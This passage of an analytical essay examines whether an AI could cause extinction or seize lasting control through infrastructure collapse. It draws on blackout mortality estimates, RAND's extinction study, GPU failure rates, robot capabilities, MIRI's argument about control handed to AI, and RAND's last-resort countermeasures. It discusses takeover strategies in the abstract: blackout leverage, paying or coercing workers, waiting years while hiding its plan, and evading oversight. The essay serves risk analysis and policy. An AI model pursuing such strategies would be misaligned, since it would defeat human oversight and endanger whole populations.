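so the December stock contains enough calories for more than three years. Just before the harvest, it falls to about half a year's worth. Most of this maize is animal feed, and it sits in the Midwest, far from the big coastal cities. Mass starvation would therefore mean that people had failed to move and distribute the grain, which is a real danger without fuel or communications. But it is one that an army with some diesel could reduce a great deal.

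The claim also requires deaths to rise extraordinarily steeply with time. Washington Examiner's *Warning* reports official figures of 574 deaths for a one-day national blackout and over 200 million for a year. But 365 days at 574 deaths each would be about 210,000, so the yearly figure assumes that an average day is almost 1,000 times as deadly as the first. The one-day figure is probably too low, since the rates in past blackouts suggest several thousand deaths. Applying those same rates to 330 million people for a whole year gives

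330 million × 8,760 hours ≈ 2,900 billion person-hours

and 1 to 3 million deaths, which is less than 1% of the population. To reach 90%, the average death rate would have to be roughly 100 to 300 times higher than in any of the four blackouts. A complete failure of food and water could do that, so this doesn't refute the claim. It does mean that almost the whole of the 90% rests on what happens after people's supplies run out, and the measured blackouts contain little evidence about that.

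Later engineering work casts more doubt on the other half of the claim, that the whole country would be dark for a year. Bartlett told the hearing that an attack would destroy the large transformers, and that buying new ones would take about a year and a half. Graham said the commission's tests supported Bartlett's description, but that the commission had lacked the money and staff for comprehensive testing. In 2019 EPRI published the results of a three-year study of EMP and the grid. It concluded that an attack could black out a region of several states, but was unlikely to bring down the whole national grid or damage large numbers of transformers.

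Power companies, which would have to pay for extra protection, fund much of EPRI's work, and supporters of the commission objected that EPRI had assumed too weak a pulse. Still, EPRI modelled the grid in detail, and a calculation that others can dispute is better evidence than an answer given at a hearing. EPRI's study does not estimate how many people would die if the power did stay off for a year.

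An AI that worked only through computers would find it even harder to cause such a blackout, because it could not use an electromagnetic pulse to burn out electronics across half a continent at once.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Even a 90% death toll would fall far short of extinction. If it occurred in every country, about 820 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. A grid failure would also have little direct effect on the approximately 700 million people who have no electricity today, though many of them depend on imported food and medicine.

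Even so, some people who build AI consider extinction a serious possibility. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI do what people intend, puts the odds at over 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That figure covers every cause, and infrastructure collapse would presumably account for only part of it.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most direct attempt to examine the physical side of the question. Michael Vermeer worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and explained their method in Scientific American. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They did not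 ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. They considered three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** The team concluded that an AI could not eliminate humanity this way, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would most likely survive and might be able to rebuild.
- **Engineered disease.** The team considered this a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them.
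- **Deliberate climate change.** Speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

The overall finding is that extinction would be very hard to cause but can't be ruled out. Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, because each would require the AI to overcome major obstacles.

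Survivors are the hardest part of all three. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 isolated communities each had a 1% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survived would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

In reality the chances are not independent, because whatever reached one community might well reach the next. But the example shows why killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone.

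RAND did not study infrastructure collapse as a separate case, but its reasoning suggests that this would be a poor way to cause extinction. A blackout does the most harm in big cities and the least in remote villages, which an AI would have the most trouble reaching afterwards. Vermeer's team concluded that the AI would have to act further even after society began to collapse.

Examining only three threats is an obvious weakness of the study. Critics replied that a very advanced AI need not limit itself to methods people have already thought of. This is fair, because the difficulty of three routes does not show that every route is difficult. But the objection is hard to use, since nobody can estimate the difficulty of an unknown method. The word "conclusively" also makes RAND's hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario can be quite dangerous without being certain to work.

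### Does takeover require killing everyone?

A more damaging objection from the same critics is that RAND set the threshold at killing every human being. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They do enough harm to convince people that resistance is pointless, or to leave them unable to resist. In May 1940 German bombers killed around 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered soon afterwards. By this reasoning, an AI only needs to make people unable to regain control. If it later wanted to kill everyone, it could take as long as it needed to reach isolated communities.

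Vermeer had already explained why the team asked the narrower question. Hundreds of AI researchers had signed a statement that described extinction as a real risk, and the team wanted to take the word literally. They would count only "a complete wipeout of our species", not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Not all of Vermeer's colleagues think this is the right test. The Debrief reports that four RAND experts were evenly divided on whether AI threatens humanity's future. The two who thought it does pointed out that extinction is not the only catastrophic outcome.

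A narrow question is worth studying, and physical evidence can do more to answer it than to answer a vague one. But Vermeer also uses the result to argue against halting AI development, saying that people should not give up its benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. The critics are right that this argument depends on loss of control also being uncertain, and that the study did not examine loss of control.

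Their example from 1940 supports them less well. German soldiers were already in the Netherlands when the Dutch surrendered. Germany could then govern because it had troops to enforce its orders and because many Dutch officials stayed in their jobs. If the same bombers had come from an enemy with no army, they would have ruined a city but left the government in place. Outside armies also drove the Germans out after five years, so the occupation would not count as a takeover in the sense used here. The example shows that control can require few deaths, but also that it requires an occupying force and the defeat of everyone who might come to the rescue.

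### What control would take

A blackout can stop a government from functioning without putting anyone else in power. To gain lasting control, an AI that had brought down a grid would have to do several things besides keeping its own computers running.

An AI that wanted obedience would have a reason to keep most of the grid intact. If it could switch a city's power off and on, it could threaten blackouts and offer to end them. It would lose that leverage by wrecking the transformers, because the city would then stay dark whatever its leaders did.

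An AI would also need people or machines to carry out its orders. Long power cuts do not reliably make people give in; Ukraine kept fighting through years of them. The AI could instead persuade or hire helpers, as several scenarios suggest, but a general blackout would shut down the phone networks it needs to reach them and the banks it needs to pay them.

Armies are another obstacle. Military bases have their own generators and fuel, and countries outside the blackout would still have working infrastructure and armed forces. An AI would have to defeat, deceive or win over all of these forces, and keep doing so for as long as anyone tried to take back control. Even severe damage to one country's grid would accomplish very little of this.

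According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause humanity to lose control. Of these, only gaining access to real-world systems is about getting into infrastructure. Axios also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s judgement that present systems could not cause such a loss of control, but notes that some AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways. The report came out early in the year, so its judgement is already somewhat dated.

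A disaster could still help an AI gain power indirectly. Officials desperate to restore electricity might give an AI emergency authority over the grid, fuel supplies and food deliveries because it could manage them faster than any human team. A short blackout would work better for this than a long one, because it would leave a government able to hand over authority and a grid worth controlling.

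## Whether AI systems could outlast the people who run their infrastructure

An AI that destroyed a power grid, or killed the people who run it, would also cut off its own electricity. The research group AI Impacts raised this problem in a reply to Yudkowsky, who had written that losing to a powerful AI could look as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. If that happened today, the reply argues, the AI would lose too:

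1. AI runs on electricity from a grid that needs people to operate its power stations and replace its broken parts.
2. It also runs on GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and these last about five to seven years.
3. New GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.
4. People now do all of this work, so killing them would destroy the system that keeps the AI running.

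An AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be confident that it had the necessary skills without testing them. If it killed everyone before testing them, its survival would depend on those skills working the first time.

The argument assumes that the AI cares about its future and judges its own needs correctly. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), imagines a weaker system that does terrible damage and only later needs maintenance that nobody is left to provide. The argument is therefore little reassurance about a careless AI, although such an AI would not gain lasting control either.

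### How long the electricity would last

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks the argument is much weaker than it looks. In Gwern's view, solar panels and small generators powered by radioactive decay can run indefinitely without attention, and nuclear and hydroelectric stations could run for weeks or months. A sensible AI could store energy or build its own power station next to a data centre, then shut down most of the grid in an orderly way instead of letting it crash. It would need only one working site to rebuild from. Gwern thinks an AI would have this option, but doesn't think it would be the best plan.

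Some of the most detailed public estimates of how long power stations run unattended come from an unlikely place. A reader of The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, asked how long the electricity would last in a zombie apocalypse. A power engineer, SDStaff Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, gave a serious answer:

| Type of power station | Likely running time without staff | Main difficulty |
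|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Critical alarms every 1 to 3 hours; bulldozers have to push coal onto a conveyor |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Some faults require an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment eventually fails |

The grid would probably fail before many of its power stations did. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours, and that hardly any sites would still have it after a week. These informal estimates date from when coal supplied 51% of American electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth, and solar farms and batteries have become common, so a modern grid might fail differently.

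Una gives shorter times for nuclear and hydroelectric stations than Gwern does. One possible reason is that a reactor can run for about 500 days between refuellings, but a fault that needs an operator would probably stop it long before it needed more fuel.

Gwern's best answer is that the AI could be the operator. Many alarms require a decision and a command, which an AI with access to the controls could supply. Una also thought that human operators with enough warning could split the grid into islands, ignore the less important alarms and keep nuclear plants running for perhaps a year or more. An AI might manage something similar until a part broke and needed physical repair.

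The power sources that need the least attention are often small. Laughing Squid's *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out* summarises an answer by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who expects off-grid sources, such as solar-powered lights in remote places, to last longest. The radioactive generator on NASA's Curiosity rover produces about 110 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 GPU can draw 700, so running one chip would take six or seven such generators.

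Solar power is a more realistic option. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the servers and cooling, they would need about 23 megawatts. If solar panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, the AI would need

23 ÷ 0.25 = 92 megawatts

of panels, plus batteries for the night. Many existing solar farms are larger than that, so Gwern is right that a small surviving base is physically possible. But most solar farms switch off automatically when the grid fails, and few have enough batteries to run a data centre all night. Somebody would have to prepare the site beforehand.

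An ordinary data centre would not last long without people to run it. Large ones typically have batteries that supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and enough fuel on site for a day or two before they need a delivery. They also need constant cooling, because chips under heavy load overheat within minutes without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that even the midday heat changed the speed of training by 1% to 2%. It also reports that the data centre's power use could change suddenly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs started or stopped work together. A large grid can just about absorb such changes, but an isolated 23-megawatt supply could not, so an AI relying on one would have to keep its workload much steadier.

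### How fast the chips would fail

Suppose the AI kept its electricity supply. Its chips would still fail one by one. Over 54 days of training Llama 3, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, according to Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. As a yearly rate, this is

148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.061

or about 6%. Another 72 interruptions came from faults in the GPUs' memory, which brings the rate to 9%. If every interruption meant a dead chip and nobody replaced any, the number still working after *t* years would be

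*N* = 16,384 × (1 − *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the yearly rate of loss. At 6% a year, half the chips would still work after 11 years.

But an interruption often doesn't mean a lost chip. The GPUs in a training job work in step, so a brief memory error or network fault can stop all of them while leaving the hardware usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that operators sometimes take servers out of service as a precaution, so a server that has been removed may not be broken.

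Newer figures from Meta are lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused only 7.4% of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the yearly rate is

2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 365 × 0.074 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8%, rising to about 3% with memory faults. One bad server can also cause repeated trouble. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to just seven servers.

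Part of this improvement came from isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. An isolated GPU stops causing interruptions but also stops doing work, so Meta's losses of usable chips may have fallen less than its interruptions.

IBM's experience was much worse. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), the company reported that 2% to 5% of its AI hardware failed each month, and that many of these failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If nobody repaired anything, the different rates would give very different results:

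| Assumed loss | Basis | Time until half are gone | Left out of 16,384 after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% a year | Newer Meta figures, faulty GPUs only | 86 years | About 15,100 |
| 3% a year | The same, with memory faults | 23 years | About 12,100 |
| 6% a year | Llama 3, faulty GPUs only | 11 years | About 8,800 |
| 9% a year | The same, with memory faults | 7 years | About 6,400 |
| 2% a month | IBM, lower figure | Just under 3 years | About 1,500 |
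| 5% a month | IBM, upper figure | 14 months | About 35 |

The 86-year figure is based on the assumption that old chips fail no more often than new ones, so it isn't a realistic lifespan for a chip. Very new chips can also be unreliable. *GPU Useful Life* quotes an analyst's figure that 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer, but attributes this to early failures that testing can catch.

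The longest records come from older machines. The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 GPUs. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* (Goedecke) reports that more than 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. But people maintained Titan, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) records three rounds of rework on its hardware.

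Goedecke also reports that Google says it still has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The five to seven years in AI Impacts' argument therefore looks more like the age at which owners prefer newer chips than the age at which old ones stop working.

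A GPU is useless if the equipment around it fails. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. GPU errors caused none of the eight system-wide outages it lists. Three came from the network, two from file storage and two from maintenance, and one followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply. During a test period, one GPU memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system had triggered a reset.

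An AI could do that kind of monitoring itself. During the training of Llama 3, automation handled all but three of the 419 unexpected interruptions without much human help. But restarting a job on other servers does not repair the broken one. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where automation cut the time needed to check a server from 29 hours to less than five within six months. The main delay in repairs was still waiting for an outside company to service the chips.

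An AI with a secure power supply would therefore have years before it ran out of chips, except at the highest failure rates. It could keep running on very few, because one copy of a large model needs only a few dozen GPUs or fewer. But as chips failed, it would have less and less computing capacity to work out how to make more.

### Making new chips

The companies that make advanced chips depend on one another across several continents. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Most of the world's advanced processors come from Taiwan, and most of the fast memory that AI chips need comes from South Korea. A silicon wafer spends about three months in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps. The factory needs very pure gases and chemicals, replacement parts, and a lot of water and electricity. If one essential item runs out, production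 stops.

AI Impacts notes that other organisations have struggled to copy this expertise even with willing staff and functioning suppliers. An AI would face the same difficulty at every level of the supply chain, because each supplier has suppliers of its own. Even basic grid equipment is slow to replace, with waits of two to three years for a large transformer.

Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the AI might avoid much of this by using a simpler kind of chip. Older chips need less precise machinery to make, but they use more electricity for the same work. Goedecke cites figures suggesting that Nvidia's B100 does five times as much work as the older A100 for twice the power, so going back to the A100 would multiply the electricity needed by 2.5. Going back twenty years would multiply it far more. An AI with plenty of solar panels might accept that, but it would still need something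 that could do the physical work of running the factory.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* cites the industry's figure of 4,664,000 robots operating in factories, with 542,000 installed in 2024. Most are stationary arms that repeat a fixed task. An AI trying to replace human workers would need robots that could move around and handle unfamiliar jobs.

Humanoid robots come closest to being able to do the work of the people who run infrastructure, but there are few of them. Live in the Future's *Humanoid deployment gap* puts 2025 shipments at about 13,000, and most of those from the biggest Chinese makers went to places such as hotels, shows and research laboratories. Humanoid Intel's *How many humanoid robots are actually deployed?* gives a count of about 20,000 in use by April 2026. Both figures are rough. For comparison, the United States alone employs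 more than 100,000 people to install and repair power lines.

Some humanoids now do useful factory work. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) describes a robot from the American company Figure that spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, and a Toyota plant in Canada took seven in April 2026, according to IIoT World. In July, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported that eight robots from the Chinese company Agibot were loading and unloading materials on a production line. Agibot expects large numbers of robots to enter factories in 2026 and 2027.

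Most of these jobs involve moving familiar objects between known places. *Agility Digits humanoid robots fetch and carry bins* explains that before Digit starts work, Agility's engineers map the site and specify the pickup point, the drop-off point and the type of object. Repair work is much less predictable, because a technician has to find the fault, reach it and deal with parts that may have rusted or bent.

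Even routine assembly is still difficult. In March 2026, two robots at the carmaker Xiaomi fitted nuts for three hours and succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. If a repair took ten such steps and the robot had only one try at each, its chance of completing the repair would be

0.902¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. A robot can often try again, but a nut dropped inside a generator may cause a new fault.

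The repair jobs that Lee mentioned in 2023, such as fixing power lines and replacing servers, still mostly need people. Some power companies use special machines on live lines, but crews bring them to the site and supervise them. None of the humanoid deployments described here involves repairing a grid or a data centre. Robots that took over this work would also have to repair one another, and somebody or something would have to make their spare parts.

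### An AI that waits

A capable AI could foresee all these problems and avoid killing anyone it needed. One LessWrong commenter argues that an AI able to kill everyone instantly would presumably have secured its independence first. Another expects that the easiest path to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for several generations. This is the strongest reply to AI Impacts, because it is consistent with all the facts about electricity, chips and repairs.

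An AI could wait for people to automate the work of running its infrastructure, as the one in *AI 2027* does. Companies already want better robots and more automated factories, so the AI might not need to do anything suspicious. Until the robots were ready, it could use pay, persuasion or threats to keep people working.

AI Impacts doubts that an AI could easily get the cooperation of everyone with the skills it would need, because they are spread across many countries and political systems. Winning them all over would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen. The objection is convincing if the AI relied on threats, because it would need some way to watch and punish workers all over the world. It is also fairly convincing if the AI relied on persuasion and the workers knew what they were supporting.

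Paying people to run the infrastructure is a much simpler solution. Power stations and chip factories already employ people who have never met the companies' owners and do not need to share the owners' aims. If an AI gained control of the companies, it could leave the staff, wages and suppliers as they were. It would also have good reason to keep banks, shops and hospitals working, since its technicians would depend on them.

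According to a summary by the news site The Sociable, RAND's extinction study also argues that an AI that used a pandemic would lose its human maintainers as the disease spread. But Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI that had already gained permanent control would be in no hurry, so it could avoid this by waiting.

AI systems' dependence on people is a strong objection to scenarios of sudden extinction but a weak one to takeover scenarios, because an AI could gain lasting control while people still ran its power stations, and replace them later or never. Such a takeover would take years, however, which would give people more chances to notice it.

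Suppose, as an invented figure, that people had a 10% chance each year of discovering the AI's plan. It would have a 90% chance of staying hidden for one year, but for ten years the chance would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. The real chance would probably be higher, because an AI that hid well in the first year would probably hide well later too. But AI companies also replace their models frequently, so an AI that waited ten years might have to rely on successors that wanted the same things.

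AI Impacts argues that people could detect an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. This is right if the AI has to build in secret, but less reassuring if companies are openly building automated factories anyway.

A better warning sign would be how long a site could keep running without people. A data centre with its own solar farm is nothing to worry about, but one that also had repair robots, years' worth of spare chips and no human visitors for months would deserve much closer attention. Governments could ask the operators of the largest data centres how long they could run without staff or deliveries, and could test the answers.

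One of Lee's readers at Understanding AI proposed going further and banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another suggested allowing repair robots only if operators on site control them. The first reader replied that inspectors could not easily check whether a robot had a hidden internet connection, but could see whether it had dexterous hands. Either rule would have to apply worldwide, and a ban would prevent robots from doing a great deal of useful work.

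Without such a rule, the time people have to notice depends mostly on how fast robots and automated industry develop, which Cotra and Lee disagree about.

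## Whether control given to AI could be taken back

Noticing a dangerous AI helps people only if they can then stop it. MIRI's essay *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will hand over control voluntarily and then fail to agree on taking it back. It disputes the view that an AI would have to seize infrastructure by force, so good defences would be enough. It also disputes the view that people can always shut AI off, so it hardly matters what they connect to it.

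The author accepts that people could physically switch off the AI at many points, but doubts that they would. The author compares relying on "we can just shut it down" to a bank relying on hackers to leave it alone, which might happen but which no security consultant would advise counting on. The argument has four premises, and some fit the evidence much better than others.

### Useful systems get connected

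Safety researchers used to debate how strictly companies would isolate a powerful AI. In practice, according to the essay, companies let their models write and run code with little supervision because it made money, and customers rushed to connect the models to every tool and database they had for the same reason.

Power companies are a harder test of this premise than software companies, because a mistake on a grid can black out a city. Much depends on whether the AI predicts, advises or controls:

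| Use | What the AI does | Who acts | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and planning | Predicts demand, weather and faults; helps study new connections | Planners and repair crews | Common |
| Advice | Suggests actions in real time | Control-room operators | Growing |
| Local control | Adjusts one process, or many customers' devices, within limits | Software | Limited |
| Control of a whole grid | Decides which power stations run and which lines carry the power | The AI | None of the operators discussed here reports it |

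*AI for the Grid*, by the American think tank CSIS, gives the results of an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators. About 70% used AI to plan or maintain their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations, which included demand forecasting, a task that doesn't control anything. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

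Reports from 2026 describe a similar pattern. American utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that the state's utilities use it for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. PJM, a large regional grid operator in the eastern United States, and the power company Duke Energy use it to speed up parts of connecting new power stations, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on connection planning, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026).

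AI is also starting to advise control room operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that can give operators recommendations at critical moments so they can decide faster. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an AI tool, built by a US national laboratory, that helps operators make sense of alarms. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for more tools to support operators and manage the grid.

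AI already controls some industrial processes directly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other security agencies co-wrote, notes that some modern controllers run small AI models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. Language models like those behind chatbots are mostly used in business systems.

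AI may gain more control over the grid through devices in customers' homes than through grid control rooms. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates solar panels, car chargers and thermostats in thousands or millions of places. CSIS credits recent advances in AI with making this possible, and cites a government projection that virtual power plants could meet 10% to 20% of peak US electricity demand by 2030. An AI could therefore control a sizeable share of a grid without anyone putting it in charge of a power station.

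Most limits on AI in control rooms come from caution rather than law. In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise keeping people involved in critical decisions. They urge care with AI that directly influences control, because a problem could grow before operators notice it, and they advise plants to decide in advance when to switch back to systems without AI.

Some binding rules require people to be present or able to step in. NERC's standards require certified operators in the control rooms of North America's high-voltage grid. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, though these duties take effect in stages. Neither set of rules requires a person to approve every action, which would be impossible because a grid's protective devices have to act faster than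 a person can react.

In September 2026, New York's utility regulator moved to require utilities to report on their AI twice a year, one of the first such rules in the United States, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). The regulator was concerned about growing dependency, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). A reporting rule doesn't stop a utility from giving AI more control, but the regulator should at least find out about it. But the reports may be hard to write. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why.

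MIRI's first premise is only partly true of the grid in 2026. Utilities are connecting AI wherever it helps them plan, but people still operate the most important switches. This could change without any new law. An executive at EPRI, the power industry's research body, told Utility Dive that what is impossible today might be standard practice in a few years.

### Competition removes human checks

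MIRI's hypothetical investment firm loses money by studying its AI's advice because studying takes time. MIRI adds that studying a superintelligent AI's advice might also be useless. People would want such an AI for problems too complicated for them, so they should expect not to understand some of its answers. The world's best Go players still can't explain many of the moves of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. A company that rejected every plan it couldn't understand would reject some of the best ones.

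This premise is weaker for electricity than for finance. Most American homes buy power from a local monopoly, so a careful utility doesn't lose customers to a reckless one, and a regulator can impose the same checks on every utility in a state. But electricity traders and power station owners do compete. Developers of new power stations also wait about five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, according to CSIS, so they have good reason to push for faster decisions.

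Human checks may disappear even without competition, simply because there are too many decisions. Suppose a virtual power plant controls a million devices and adjusts each one four times an hour. A person who approved one adjustment every ten seconds would get through 360 an hour, so checking them all would take

4,000,000 ÷ 360 ≈ 11,000 people

working at the same time. No company would hire them. It would instead set limits, such as how far the temperature in a home may drift, and let the software decide everything within those limits.

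People remain in control under this arrangement if they understand the limits and can enforce them, but they could gradually lose that understanding. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. After several years without an accident, managers might relax the limits a little each year until they had handed over control without ever deciding to.

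### Dependence makes withdrawal costly

The essay illustrates its third premise with a hospital that uses AI to increase the number of lives it saves each week from 100 to 200. People would not see removing the AI as a return to normal, even though everyone recently considered 100 normal, because another 100 patients a week would die whom the hospital could have saved.

This example assumes that the hospital could still save 100 people a week without AI. If its doctors had lost some of their old skills through lack of practice, it might save only 50, and withdrawing the AI would lose 150 lives a week instead of 100. How hard it is to take control back therefore depends partly on choices people make years earlier. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI. Such skills kept some Russian meat plants running during the 2025 cyberattack.

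Engineers can design systems to keep running without their AI. Saman Zonouz, who studies the security of power systems, argues in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the aim should be a grid that keeps running safely when its AI fails or is attacked. Such a grid could also keep running if people deliberately switched the AI off. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's competitive AI strategy. If Jackson is right, competition will sometimes reward organisations that can manage without AI.

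The essay goes too far in claiming that going backwards is never acceptable. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. The grounding cost the industry billions of dollars, but regulators could not ignore the deaths, and airlines had other planes. But an AI secretly preparing to take control might run a power grid perfectly, so regulators would have no accidents to point to, and they might have no other way to run the grid.

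### Disagreement prevents a shutdown

For the fourth premise, the essay describes a scenario in which researchers discover a terrible threat that people could avert by turning off the internet for three days. Nobody has enough authority to make this happen. Americans on the left and right do not trust the same experts, and neither do the leaders of Europe, Russia and China. No matter how many scientists and generals supported the shutdown, others would organise against it.

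The essay gives a historical example from 1931. After Thomas Edison died, the US government briefly considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would waste tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives. President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The author argues that if people would not accept two minutes without power, they would hardly accept several days without it because of a danger that many did not believe in.

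But nobody was in danger in 1931, so the objectors were right. A better test is the Texas freeze of February 2021, when ERCOT cut power to millions of people to save the rest of the grid. There was no time for a public debate, and ERCOT did not need one because it already had the authority and a procedure. People can therefore carry out a very painful shutdown without agreeing on it at the time, as long as they have agreed beforehand who decides. This is probably consistent with the essay's position, since the essay calls for people to start building such arrangements now.

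The author's point about timing is much harder to answer. While AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity, it seems too early to shut them down. When they might be strong enough, knowledgeable people will disagree about whether they are, and each new system will be more useful than the last. Experts on both sides could make reasonable judgements from the same unclear evidence until it was too late to shut the systems down.

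### Three last-resort responses

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic responses people could try if they waited too long to take back control. The paper assumes that an AI outside human control poses an imminent, catastrophic threat and has spread around the world or soon will. It also assumes that this AI could survive without human maintainers, which no present AI could do for long.

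Vermeer chose responses that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. The paper did not cover non-technical responses or local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. The findings are therefore little help in judging whether people could shut down an AI that was still in only a few places.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space would produce pulses intended to wreck the AI's hardware. Buildings would weaken the pulses, and Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without trying it. As a rough illustration, Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a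 nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

**Global internet shutdown.** The internet has no central switch, so stopping it would require many organisations in many countries to act together. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect all of it in time. A partial shutdown might slow an AI's spread, but copies that were already running would remain, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet. A shutdown could also disrupt banks, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of critical infrastructure, which all rely on the internet.

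**Specialised AI.** People could release AI tools that spread from computer to computer, to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two responses, and it would do less damage to infrastructure. The tools could also use whole data centres. But they are only an idea so far, and people might lose control of them as well, because the tools may need a lot of independence to defeat a rogue AI. Strict limits may make them too weak to do so.

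Vermeer suggests that the three might work better in combination, though even that could fail. Vermeer calls the paper preliminary. Its main conclusions are that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. The claim that people can always shut an AI down is therefore wrong in the extreme case Vermeer studied. Vermeer notes that in less extreme cases with identifiable targets, authorities might simply cut the power to a group of data centres.

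### The Robot Insurgency exercise

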